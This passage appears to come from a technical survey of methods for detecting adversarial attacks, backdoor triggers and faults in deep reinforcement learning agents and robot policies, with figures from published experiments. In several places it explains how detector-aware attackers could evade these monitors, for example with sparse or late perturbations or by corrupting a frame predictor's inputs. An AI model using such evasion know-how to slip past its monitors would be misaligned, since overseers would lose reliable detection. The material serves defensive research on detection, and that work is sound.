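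Attackers who knew about PolicyGuard had limited success. In two of the two-player games, they chose losing actions close enough to normal ones to keep the variance at its clean level, but the agent did not learn the backdoor until more than 40% of its training data was poisoned. By then it played worse even without the trigger, and its variance had risen. In Breakout, PolicyGuard still detected an optimised pixel trigger with an AUROC of 0.837. However, Guo and Huang refitted the Gaussian process after the attacker had finished, so the attacker had optimised against an outdated detector.

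### What each score needs

The costs of these detectors differ more than their AUROCs might suggest.

| Score | Access while running | Extra training | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Action probabilities | None, but the best version needs an early copy of the policy | Only enough to set a threshold |
| Bootstrap variance | Q-values from every head | The agent itself must train with several heads | The agent's own training data |
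| Mahalanobis distance | Last hidden layer | None beyond a mean and covariance per action | More observations per action than activations |
| Standard detectors on activations | All hidden layers | A small anomaly detector | 500 steps from separate episodes |
| PolicyGuard | Observations and actions | A recurrent network and a Gaussian process | 20,000 episodes, with final rewards |

Hidden activations are a practical starting point for an engineer who owns the network, because the policy already computes them to choose its action, so collecting them takes little extra computation. The bootstrap method is difficult to add to a trained agent with one head, because the agent would need retraining.

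A buyer who cannot inspect a controller's internals can use only PolicyGuard, and has to trust that the 20,000 calibration episodes contain no triggers. Guo and Huang acknowledge that a clean environment may be unavailable, or may differ from the one where the agent will work. If it differs, ordinary steps after deployment could look unfamiliar and raise false alarms.

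## Comparing the agent's sequence of actions with its normal record

PolicyGuard needs the agent's observations as well as its actions, and a very large clean record. Simpler black-box detectors use only the agent's sequence of actions or the path it takes. A trained agent tends to repeat patterns, such as moving a paddle the same way for several steps, and a perturbation that keeps changing its decisions disrupts these patterns.

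### Which action follows which

Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, introduced the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3). It uses a bigram model, a table of the probability of each action given the previous one. They also tried longer sequences, but pairs worked best. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the frozen agent for 12 clean episodes and fill in the table. This is the learned table.
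2. Run another 24 clean episodes. At each step, build a second table from the current episode so far and measure its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the learned one. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these values, or at their maximum.
3. After deployment, start a new table in each episode, update it at every step, and ignore the divergence for an initial period.
4. Raise an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for a set share of a window, such as 90% of 200 steps.

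If $p(b\mid a)$ is the learned probability that action $b$ follows action $a$, and $q(b\mid a)$ is its frequency in the current episode, the KL divergence for that previous action is

$$D=\sum_b q(b\mid a)\ln\frac{q(b\mid a)}{p(b\mid a)}.$$

Suppose a clean agent with two actions repeats its last action with probability 0.9, and an attack lowers this to 0.6. The KL divergence of the attacked distribution from the clean one is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)=0.31$ nats. Swapping the two distributions would give 0.23, so calibration and deployment must use the same order.

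A clean agent can reach 0.31 by chance early in an episode. After five transitions, it has an 8% chance of having switched at least twice, which is enough to reach that value. After twenty, the chance of an equally high switching rate is about 1 in 2,400. Real agents have more actions, and the table must include enough transitions from each of them, so AD3 has to wait before its score is reliable. In Pong, it ignores the first 400 steps and then needs at least 180 high values, so it can't raise an alarm before about step 580. The agent acts every four frames at 60 frames per second, so the earliest alarm comes nearly 40 seconds into the game.

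### Results in three Atari games

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 on DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is a close relative of A3C) with a perturbation budget of 0.01. One of their five attacks, FGSM, computes a new perturbation for each observation. The other four compute one perturbation and add it to every later observation. UAP-S and UAP-O search for a perturbation that changes the action in most states, while OSFW and OSFW(U) average the gradient over many states. The theory behind the second-order gradient score doesn't cover fixed perturbations like these, but that limitation doesn't apply to AD3, which doesn't use the observations.

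In Pong, AD3 flagged every attacked episode and raised no false alarms, whatever the agent or attack. In Freeway, it also raised no false alarms but missed some attacks. It flagged 80% of the episodes in which FGSM was used against the DQN agent. Against the PPO agent, it flagged 50% of episodes with OSFW and 60% with OSFW(U).

Tekgul and Marchal explain that AD3 missed these attacks because they changed few actions, as few as 20% to 30% in some episodes. The PPO agent still scored well under the attacks that AD3 missed, so those misses did little harm. The misses are more worrying for the DQN agent, whose average score fell from 34 to 0 under FGSM. An attack can evidently ruin a game without changing the order of actions enough for AD3 to detect it every time.

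Breakout was the hardest game. Attacked episodes could end after 112 steps, so the detector had to start at step 60, before its table had settled, and use a 40-step window. As a result, clean episodes looked abnormal too. For the DQN agent, only about 70% of the detector's alarms were real against four of the attacks. Against OSFW(U), it caught 20% of attacked episodes, and only 20% of its alarms were real. It also raised false alarms for the PPO agent, but none for the A2C agent. In slides on the same work, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues describe AD3 as not effective in Breakout.

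Even the perfect scores in Pong are weaker evidence than they look, because the evaluation used only ten episodes per setting. A detector that raises no false alarm in ten clean episodes could still raise one in as many as 26% of clean episodes overall, at 95% confidence. Tekgul and Marchal also chose AD3's settings for each game and agent with a search that maximised a combination of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and TPR. Such a search needs attacked episodes, which an engineer facing an unknown attack would lack.

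In the next experiment, the Pong agent could suspend the game when AD3 raised an alarm. It lost no games under any attack, even when the perturbation budget was doubled to 0.02. An agent trained for robustness lost at least nine games in ten at that budget. However, a suspended game does not count as a loss, so the experiment shows only that the alarm came before the game ended.

### Late and occasional attacks

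AD3's table covers the whole episode so far, so a long clean start makes a later attack harder to detect. In the two-action example, a threshold of 0.044 nats corresponds to a repeat rate of 0.8. If the attack begins after 1,000 clean transitions, it has to last 500 transitions before the episode's average repeat rate falls to 0.8. A table built only from recent steps would reflect the attack sooner, but it would contain fewer transitions and be noisier.

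Attacking less often makes the attack even harder to detect. If the attack affects one transition in ten, the overall repeat rate falls only from 0.9 to 0.87, and the divergence drops from 0.31 to 0.005 nats. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that a detector-aware attacker could evade AD3 this way, but they argue that the attack would also become less effective. Kos and Song's timed attack on Pong gives reason to doubt this, because it did great damage while perturbing few frames.

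AD3 also does not account for the situation in which the agent acts, so a level that requires more changes of direction raises the divergence just as an attack does. The table does not show what caused the divergence, whereas the information shared between actions and their outcomes may help to distinguish faulty sensors from changed dynamics.

### Edit distance between trajectories

Two trajectories can have similar tables of action pairs and still differ in their overall order. Edit distance compares whole sequences by the minimum number of operations needed to turn one into the other. Levenshtein distance allows inserting, deleting or replacing one symbol, and Damerau–Levenshtein distance also allows swapping two neighbouring symbols. Each operation counts as 1, so the distance between the paths ABCDE and ACBDE is 2 under the first measure and 1 under the second.

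The standard algorithm fills a table with one cell for every pair of positions in the two sequences. Comparing two 500-step episodes takes 250,000 cells, and comparing each of 100 recent episodes with each of 100 reference episodes takes 2.5 billion. This is manageable for an occasional check, but repeating it at every step takes a lot of computation.

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, used ten such measures, including normalised versions, to detect changes in dynamics. They applied the measures to sequences of the states an agent visits, but the same measures work on actions. In their first task, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 maze, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. They changed the dynamics by adding random noise to these probabilities at levels from 0.1 to 0.4.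 At each level, they ran 1,000 episodes, measured each episode's distance from the optimal path, and used Welch's t-test to compare the average distance with that in the unchanged maze.

With a deterministic policy, the Levenshtein distance gave a statistically significant difference at every noise level. But the average did not rise steadily with the noise:

| Noise level | Mean Levenshtein distance |
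|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 |
| 0.1 | 2.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.19 |
| 0.3 | 3.05 |
| 0.4 | 2.73 |

At a level of 0.2, the agent stayed closer to the optimal path than in the unchanged maze, probably because Lee and Shim drew one random set of altered probabilities per level and some sets make the route easier. An alarm that responds only to larger distances would miss such a change. The distance is also a poor guide to the severity of a change.

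The significant results are also of little use for judging single episodes. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, a path from the maze with noise 0.1 is farther from the optimal path than a clean one only about 52% of the time, and even at 0.3 only about 60%. The test reached significance because it pooled thousands of comparisons. Several of these came from overlapping parts of the same episode, so they were not independent and the p-values are probably too small. When the policy chose its actions at random according to their values, several measures missed some changes. For example, the Levenshtein distance no longer detected a noise level of 0.2.

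The second task was CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Lee and Shim raised gravity from 3.0 to 4.4 and the pole length from 0.5 to 1.9, both in steps of 0.2, and compared neighbouring settings. They divided each of the four state variables into ten ranges and gave every combination of ranges its own symbol. In the Levenshtein distance, a replacement counts as 1 whether the two states are adjacent or far apart, so unlike window statistics of the raw observations, the distance does not preserve the size of a deviation.

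The normalised Damerau–Levenshtein similarity detected all 14 changes, as did a similarity based on dynamic time warping, which stretches sequences to align them. The plain Levenshtein distance detected only 8. But the researchers trained a new DQN for every setting, and two separately trained networks can behave differently even in identical environments. The detected differences may therefore partly reflect a change in the policy, so these results are weak evidence of how well the measures would work on a frozen agent, whose policy stays the same when gravity changes.

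Across both tasks, the measures raised one false alarm in 40 comparisons without drift. A test at the 5% level should produce about two, so this result does not indicate unusual reliability. Each comparison also used a large set of episodes, so the method is better suited to detecting slow wear than an attack in progress.

### Teammates that predict each other's actions

AD3 and the edit measures need discrete symbols, but robots often output continuous commands. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) presents a detector for cooperative teams with continuous actions. The attacker takes over one agent's actions, and that agent's teammates try to detect the attack. A teammate has an advantage over a detector inside the victim because it observes the situation independently. If an attacker falsifies the victim's observations,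 an action that looks normal given those observations can still look wrong to a teammate.

Each teammate runs a recurrent network that takes its own history of observations and predicts the other agent's next action. The network outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$. The score compares the probability density of the actual action $a_t$ with the highest density of the prediction:

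$$z_t=\ln\frac{f(a_t)}{\max_x f(x)}=-\tfrac12(a_t-\mu_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t).$$

The score $z_t$ is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the predictions are correct and the actions have $d$ dimensions, $z_t$ has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$ at every step, even as the situation and the prediction change. This solves AD3's problem of treating every situation alike.

For example, a network might predict a one-dimensional action of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An actual action of 0.5 is three standard deviations away, so the score is −4.5. The expected score is −0.5, so this score is 4 below it, or about 5.7 standard deviations of the score.

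The detector keeps two CUSUMs of standardised deviations, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high. The second detects an agent that behaves too predictably. For example, an attacker who always chose the predicted mean would score 0 at every step, which is above the expected value.

Kazari and colleagues support the normal approximation by showing that average clean scores lie close to $-d/2$, such as −2.010 against an expected −2. This check is weaker than it seems, because training fits the size of $\Sigma_t$ to the data, and at the optimum the average score would equal $-d/2$ whatever the shape of the distribution. If the real distribution has longer tails than a normal distribution, the sums will vary more than the theory predicts, so clean episodes are still needed to set the thresholds.

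They tested the detector in four simulated tasks. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Tag, three agents chase a fourth. World Comm is a larger chase in which a leader with nine-dimensional actions coordinates the pursuers. In Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball. The table gives the AUROC per episode, with the team's average reward in brackets.

| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
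|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (−12.7) | – (101.8) | – (37.6) | – (228.6) |
| Trained to minimise reward | 0.996 (−107.6) | 0.993 (64.9) | 0.995 (26.7) | 0.999 (83.1) |
| Random actions | 0.995 (−75.6) | 0.843 (68.1) | 0.677 (30.4) | 0.997 (202.1) |
| Small gradient steps | 0.674 (−42.7) | 0.653 (90.4) | 0.884 (34.7) | 0.581 (215.1) |
| Detector-aware, weaker penalty | 0.929 (−96.9) | 0.988 (65.1) | 0.992 (27.8) | 0.907 (95.5) |
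| Detector-aware, stronger penalty | 0.954 (−89.6) | 0.968 (69.2) | 0.912 (30.1) | 0.876 (139.3) |

The most damaging attack was almost perfectly detectable in every task. However, the results do not fully support Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In World Comm, random actions reduced the reward about as much as the stealthier detector-aware attack did, but were detected with an AUROC of only 0.677. In Multiwalker, the gradient attack had an AUROC of 0.674 and lowered the reward by 30 points, about a third of the drop caused by the most damaging attack.

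The detector-aware attackers could see the scores, and their training penalised any deviation from the expected value. In Pistonball, the stealthier one still did 61% of the worst attack's damage and lowered the AUROC to 0.876. Neither attacker optimised directly against the CUSUM sums, so a better-designed attack might do more.

The detector caught damaging attacks in fewer than five steps on average, even at a very low FPR, although this average excludes episodes in which it missed the attack. AD3 needs hundreds of steps because it must build a new table in each episode, whereas these networks learn normal behaviour beforehand from 5,000 to 20,000 clean episodes.

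The covariance matrix matters because the components of an action are often correlated. When Kazari and colleagues treated them as independent, the AUROC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. The detector was also sensitive to the CUSUM slack, which an engineer would have to choose without knowing the attack. In Multiwalker, raising the slack from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AUROC against random actions from 0.99 to 0.55.

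An earlier detector from the same group, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), predicts probabilities for discrete actions. It can handle continuous actions if each dimension is divided into three ranges, but a nine-dimensional action then needs 19,683 outputs, compared with 54 for the new method. The discrete version did worse than the new method against the most damaging attack in every task, with an AUROC of 0.758 in Pistonball. It did better against small gradient steps in Tag, with an AUROC of 0.858, possibly because a small change can push an action from one range into another.

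Kazari and colleagues also let each teammate apply the Mahalanobis framework for single agents to its own observations. In Multiwalker and Tag, the framework's AUROC never exceeded 0.61. A compromised teammate hardly changed what the others observed, so they had to watch its actions directly to detect the compromise.

### Robot policies that plan several actions ahead

Some robot policies output a plan of several future actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Consecutive plans overlap, so a monitor can check whether they agree. Engineers mostly train these policies to imitate human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, and the monitors are designed to detect task failure, not attacks.

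*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system with two monitors. The first, STAC, measures how much the policy's distribution over actions changes from one plan to the next on the steps that both plans cover. For example, if each plan covers 16 steps and the robot executes 8 before replanning, consecutive plans overlap on 8 steps. STAC compares distributions rather than single plans because a policy may have several good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side. It sets its threshold from successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure.

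STAC detects erratic behaviour, so it can miss a stalled robot that keeps producing the same useless plan. A perturbation that pushed the robot steadily in one wrong direction could escape STAC for the same reason. Sentinel's second monitor therefore shows video of the run to a vision-language model, which answers questions about whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors detected over 97% of failures by diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. A warning at any time during a failed run counted as a detection, so some warnings may have come too late to help.

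STAC alone did much worse in a later comparison. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested it on $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Over 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, STAC's AUROC per episode was 0.477. Because this is below 0.5, plans tended to agree slightly more in failed runs than in successful ones, as they would if the robot often stalled. The comparison left out Sentinel's video monitor, which is designed to catch such failures.

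Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor estimates progress from the policy's hidden activations. They train a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict the share of the task that remains. The training data contains only successful runs, with labels that fall evenly from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The score is

$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\Big(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\Big),$$

where $\hat\zeta_t$ is the probe's estimate and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. A probe output of 0.60 would then give a score of 0.35, which means the robot is behind schedule.

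In simulation, the probe's AUROC was 0.909 per episode and 0.788 per step. On a real robot arm, its per-step AUROC averaged 0.78 over six tasks, compared with 0.45 for STAC. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per step.

Part of this success may come from the formula's use of elapsed time, which would raise the score even if the probe's output never changed. Successful runs end when the robot finishes, while failed runs probably continue to the time limit and so would reach higher scores anyway. Elapsed time inflated a detector's AUROC in the same way in Mittag and colleagues' clean lander runs. Comparing the score with a plain timer would help measure how much the activations add.

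The alarms also came late. At an FPR of 5%, the probe had detected no failures after a quarter of the episode, 19% after half, and 64% by the end. It did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans into a bowl, with an AUROC of 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the beans can spill by chance while the robot's movements are normal, and that a spill changes too little of the image to affect the activations.

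## Checking what the agent sees against what should have followed its last action

If the lunar lander fires its main engine, its next reading should show a slower fall. A reading that shows a faster fall is suspicious, even if the lander has often received that reading in normal flight and the policy responds to it confidently. Scores that depend only on the current observation can't detect this mismatch, so a detector needs some record or model of what normally follows each observation and action.

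### Visual foresight

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used a frame predictor to protect agents that play Atari games. At each step, their detector does the following:

1. Predict the current frame, $\hat o_t$, from several earlier frames and the actions that followed them.
2. Run the policy on both the received frame $o_t$ and the predicted frame $\hat o_t$.
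3. Add up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:
$$D_t=\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid o_t)-\pi(a\mid\hat o_t)\big|.$$
4. Raise an alarm if $D_t$ exceeds a threshold.

The distance $D_t$ lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the policy assigns three actions probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 on the predicted frame. If it assigns them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on the received frame, the distance is 0.10. If an attack changes the probabilities on the received frame to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the distance is 1.30.

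Comparing the frames pixel by pixel would probably work less well, because the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.003, which is likely smaller than the predictor's ordinary errors. The policy amplifies the attacker's tiny change, but the predictor's errors have little effect on the policy's output unless they alter something that matters for choosing an action.

Lin and colleagues trained DQN agents on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game they trained the predictor on a million frames, recorded while the agent took a random action 30% of the time, so the predictor also learned the results of actions the policy rarely chooses. They tested the detector, which needs no examples of attacks, against FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

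The results appear as precision-recall curves, without summary numbers. In all five games, the curves compared favourably with those of three detectors from image classification. One of the three was an autoencoder with nearly the same architecture as the predictor and the same amount of training data, but no information about actions.

The test conditions favoured all the detectors, because the attacker perturbed half of the steps and only perturbations that changed the agent's action counted as attacks. Under these conditions, a detector with 90% precision and a 90% TPR would have an FPR of about 10% per step, which is far too high for an agent that is rarely attacked.

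### Acting on the predicted frame

After an alarm, the agent can choose its action from the predicted frame instead of the received one. Lin and colleagues found that agents with this defence kept playing well even when the attack covered a large share of the steps. Taking a random action after each alarm did not work nearly as well.

This repair assumes that the observation is wrong. If gravity changes, the observation is accurate and the prediction is wrong, so the agent would respond to what should have happened under the old physics. The lander that acted on stale readings after false alarms shows how harmful this can be. An engineer would therefore need some evidence that the sensor is at fault before letting predictions replace observations for long.

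### When the earlier frames are also perturbed

The predictor's inputs may be under attack too. Lin and colleagues expected this to matter little, because the attacker computes each perturbation to fool the policy, not the predictor. Their plots support this for an attacker who does not know about the detector. During attacks on 200 consecutive frames, the distance stayed visibly higher than in the clean periods between attacks.

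They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, but they described two strategies such an attacker could use. The first is to start perturbing frames early enough to corrupt everything the predictor uses. They argue that this would make detection easier because the attacker would have to perturb more steps. However, the detector responds only to differences in action probabilities, so early perturbations that barely change those probabilities would add little to the score.

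The second strategy is to make the predictor output a frame that misleads the policy. Lin and colleagues knew of no predictor that could produce adversarial examples for another network, but a predicted frame that shows the wrong situation may be enough. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes attacks on world models, the learned models of the environment that some agents use for planning. One attack slightly changes the observation so that the model encodes it as a different state, and the agent then plans from the wrong state. The attack assumes full access to the model's weights, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that predictors resist small perturbations.

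A sustained attack may escape detection even without such planning. If the agent keeps perturbed frames in its four-frame input, replacing only the newest one leaves three perturbed frames in place. The policy could then choose the attacker's action on both stacks, so the distance would be small.

### Scoring the prediction error

If the observation is a short list of physical readings, a detector can use the prediction error directly. Danesh and Fern built a benchmark for such detectors from seven simulated tasks. It has four sensor faults (noise, shutdown, miscalibration and slow drift) and four dynamics changes (wind from either side, altered gravity, and altered body parts or motor power). They chose faults too mild to make the agent fail at once, because a crash is easy to detect and an alarm at that point would come too late.

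Their main detector predicts each reading with five recurrent networks, each of which draws eight random samples from the range of likely values. The score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the actual reading. The networks take only past observations as input, not actions, so they learn what usually follows under the frozen policy.

The AUROC for sensor faults was at least 0.979 in six of the seven tasks, and 0.740 in Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. For dynamics changes it was between 0.783 and 0.867. The exact values are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives lower overall averages for the same detector, and a later group could not reproduce the results.

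The changes that were harder to detect also reduced the lander's average reward more. It was 214 in clean runs, 147 with the sensor faults and 104 with the dynamics changes. A dead sensor makes a reading jump suddenly, whereas slightly stronger gravity makes every step differ a little from what the networks predict.

Slow sensor drift is difficult to detect for a similar reason. Suppose a position sensor drifts by 0.001 per step. After 200 steps it is wrong by 0.2, but a network that predicts the next reading from the last one starts from a value that is already wrong, so the drift adds only about 0.001 to its error. Predicting 20 steps ahead would raise that to about 0.02. In the experiments, predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved the detection of drift but made sensor shutdown harder to detect. Predicting further ahead also adds to the delay, since the detector has to wait for the reading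 it predicted.

### The smallest error among many predictions

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, included the action in the prediction. Their detector, PEDM, consists of five networks, each trained on a different random sample of clean transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network and scores the transition by the best of these 1,000 guesses:

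$$h_t=\min_{j}\;\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\hat s^{(j)}_{t+1,i}-s_{t+1,i}\big)^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the state and $j$ runs over the guesses.

Taking the minimum makes the score tolerate ordinary randomness. Suppose the networks predict a mean of 0 for a single value, and the actual value is 1.5. If the environment is noisy and the predicted standard deviation is 1, some of the 1,000 guesses will fall very close to 1.5, so the score is almost zero. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.1, the highest guess will be around 0.32 and the score about 1.4. The mean prediction is off by 1.5 in both cases, but the outcome is surprising only in the second, where the error is much larger than the predicted noise.

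The same tolerance can hide faults. A network that has learned the environment badly may predict too wide a range, so that even an abnormal outcome is close to one of its sampled predictions. Drawing more samples makes this worse, because with enough of them the smallest error approaches zero for any outcome. Haider and colleagues did not see this with 200 samples per network.

They tested PEDM on four simulated robot tasks, using frozen policies trained with TD3, a method for continuous actions. At a random time in each episode, they changed the body's mass, scaled the action, shifted it, added noise to it, or pushed on part of the robot. The table gives the average AUROC per step for severe changes. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far each state, action and next state lie from the most similar clean examples.

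| Detector | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Danesh and Fern's recurrent networks | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The benefit of using the action in detection is clearest in Cartpole. The agent corrected for the disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2% and it stayed in familiar states. Detectors that looked for unusual states therefore had little to detect, but PEDM could still detect that the actions were not having their usual effect. A score taken from inside the policy would probably have missed these changes too.

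For changes of about 1%, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. Missing these changes was mostly harmless because they hardly affected the agents' rewards. When Nasvytis and colleagues later ran PEDM on Cartpole and Reacher, its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 1.0 depending on the disturbance.

Haider and colleagues also used Danesh and Fern's benchmark, but only its four sensor faults. PEDM detected noise with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every task, but its AUROC for slow drift fell as low as 0.57 in CartPole, so including the action does not solve the drift problem.

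Using the disagreement between the networks as the score, much as UBOOD does with value estimates, worked far less well, with an AUROC of 0.49 in Cartpole and 0.48 in Reacher. Haider and colleagues suspect that the five networks often made the same confident mistake in an abnormal situation. Comparing the predictions with what happened exposes such a mistake.

### Repairing an observation after an alarm

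*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses one network to detect attacked observations and another to repair them. Both are recurrent variational autoencoders, which compress a sequence of observations into a short random code and rebuild the observations from it. The detector is trained to reproduce clean sequences, and it raises an alarm if any number in the current observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. The second network is trained to turn attacked observations back into clean ones, and the policy uses its output only after an alarm. Neither network takes the agent's actions as input.

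To train the second network, the researchers computed perturbations for recorded clean observations, so no robot had to fall during training. They used two attacks, one that pushes the policy's action as far as possible from its original choice and one that lowers the Q-value. They then tested the defence on these two and two more. In one of the new attacks, a trained adversary chooses the perturbations. In the other, a planner searches for a harmful sequence of actions and makes the policy follow it.

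On clean runs, the detector classified at least 95% of observations correctly. With attacks, its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, was above 0.94 except for the PPO agent in Hopper, a one-legged robot, where false alarms lowered it to 0.82 and 0.88 against two of the attacks. The detector missed fewer than 4% of attacked observations, but Xiong and colleagues had tuned the threshold to bring that share close to zero, which an engineer facing an unknown attack could not do.

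An accuracy of 95% still allows 50 false alarms in a clean 1,000-step episode. These did little harm, since the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their clean reward. The second network also learned from clean observations, so a false alarm usually replaces a good reading with a similar one. This is safer than stopping the agent or repeating an old reading.

For each agent, the next table shows the attack that left the defended agent with the lowest reward. The last column compares that reward with the defended agent's reward in clean runs.

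| Agent | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 390 | 2,219 | 63% |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 | 271 | 2,615 | 82% |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 | 751 | 4,005 | 85% |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 | 35% |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 91% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 | 833 | 3,765 | 49% |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | −46 | 2,137 | 37% |
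| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | −157 | 1,042 | 19% |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 | 454 | 4,042 | 74% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 | 38% |

The defence helped every agent, but half of them still lost more than half their reward. It missed few attacks, so the main weakness is probably in how it repairs the observations. The denoised observations were still slightly wrong, and in some tasks small errors at important moments may make a robot fall.

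Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about both networks. In the worst case, the defended TD3 agent in Ant, a four-legged robot, earned 28% less reward than under the ordinary version of the same attack. Its reward fell from 3,516 to about 2,530, or 44% of its clean value.

In 23 of the 40 combinations of agent and attack, the reward rose when the attacker knew about the defence. An informed attacker could always fall back on the ordinary attack, so this suggests that the search for better perturbations worked poorly. A possible reason is that the formulas in the paper's appendix make the attacker maximise the distance between the true observation and the detector's reconstruction of the attacked one. Since the attacked observation stays within a small budget $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the alarm score is at least this distance minus $\varepsilon$, so maximising the distance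 tends to set off the alarm. If the experiments followed these formulas, they provide little evidence about an attacker who tries to keep the score low.

### Clustering transitions without a model

Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, use clustering instead of prediction. They treat each transition as a point made up of the state, action, next state and reward. The k-means algorithm sorts the points from clean runs into up to 1,024 clusters, and a new transition's score is its distance from the nearest cluster centre.

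A 3-by-3 maze illustrates the idea. The agent moves up from the bottom row to the middle row, but an attacker reports that it is in the top row. The agent has visited both cells before, so a detector that examines one state at a time raises no alarm. But no clean run contains a two-cell jump, so the transition lies far from every cluster.

The experiments covered a 10-by-10 grid and three small control tasks, with about 25,000 clean transitions for each. Using 1,024 clusters, the detector caught 84% to 100% of attacks in the grid, 69% to 86% in CartPole, 61% to 80% in Mountain Car (where a weak car must rock its way up a hill), and 83% to 100% in Acrobot (a two-part pendulum). These rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives no false positive rate for the same thresholds. Each threshold was the average distance of a cluster's clean members from its centre. If these distances are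 spread evenly around their average, about half of all clean transitions would raise a false alarm. The grid is an exception because 1,024 clusters were enough to give every distinct transition its own centre.

The detector's AUROC was above 0.8 in the grid and CartPole, and lower in Mountain Car, where small perturbations were enough to mislead the agent. One attack drove the agent somewhere unfamiliar and then stopped. The detector kept flagging the steps that followed, which counted as false positives because the observations were accurate again. An operator might still want those alarms, since the agent was in trouble.

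Plain distances also depend on the units of measurement. In Mountain Car, position covers a range of 1.8 and velocity a range of 0.14, so even a large error in velocity barely changes the distance unless the engineer rescales the variables. A cluster centre also represents many transitions at once, so it can't capture how the next state depends on small differences in the current one. Haider and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector, which works similarly, matched PEDM in HalfCheetah but did far worse in Cartpole.

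### What a poor model costs

The amount of clean data needed varies widely. Haider and colleagues used 50 episodes per task, while Xiong and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Images require more data than short lists of readings. Lin and colleagues tested copies of their Pong predictor saved at different points in training, and the more accurate copies detected attacks better.

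A poor model makes large errors on clean transitions, so the engineer must either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more faults. Haider and colleagues had this problem in HalfCheetah. With the threshold at the highest clean score, PEDM's F1 score was 0.60. About half the test steps were faulty, so a detector that raised an alarm at every step would have scored 0.67. Lowering the threshold to the average clean score raised F1 to 0.83 but would flag a large share of clean steps.

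Prediction errors also change during an episode. A lander is easier to predict in free fall than when its legs touch the ground, so a threshold that suits the landing may be too lenient for the descent. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* found that eight of fifteen detectors, including PEDM, gave significantly different scores to the early and late parts of clean runs. The detector it recommends uses a single network to predict the next state and computes how improbable the actual state is. It then compares this value with its mean and standard deviation in clean runs at the same time step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

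The study tested these adjustments on a closely related version of the detector, using faults of medium severity. Calibrating each time step separately raised the AUROC by only 0.009 but brought alarms about 16 steps sooner. Averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040 and delayed alarms by about 4 steps. This version took 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM, which ranked fourth of the fifteen detectors. Calibration by time step works best when episodes follow a similar schedule. If one lander touches down at step 200 and another at step 350, the same time step covers very different situations.

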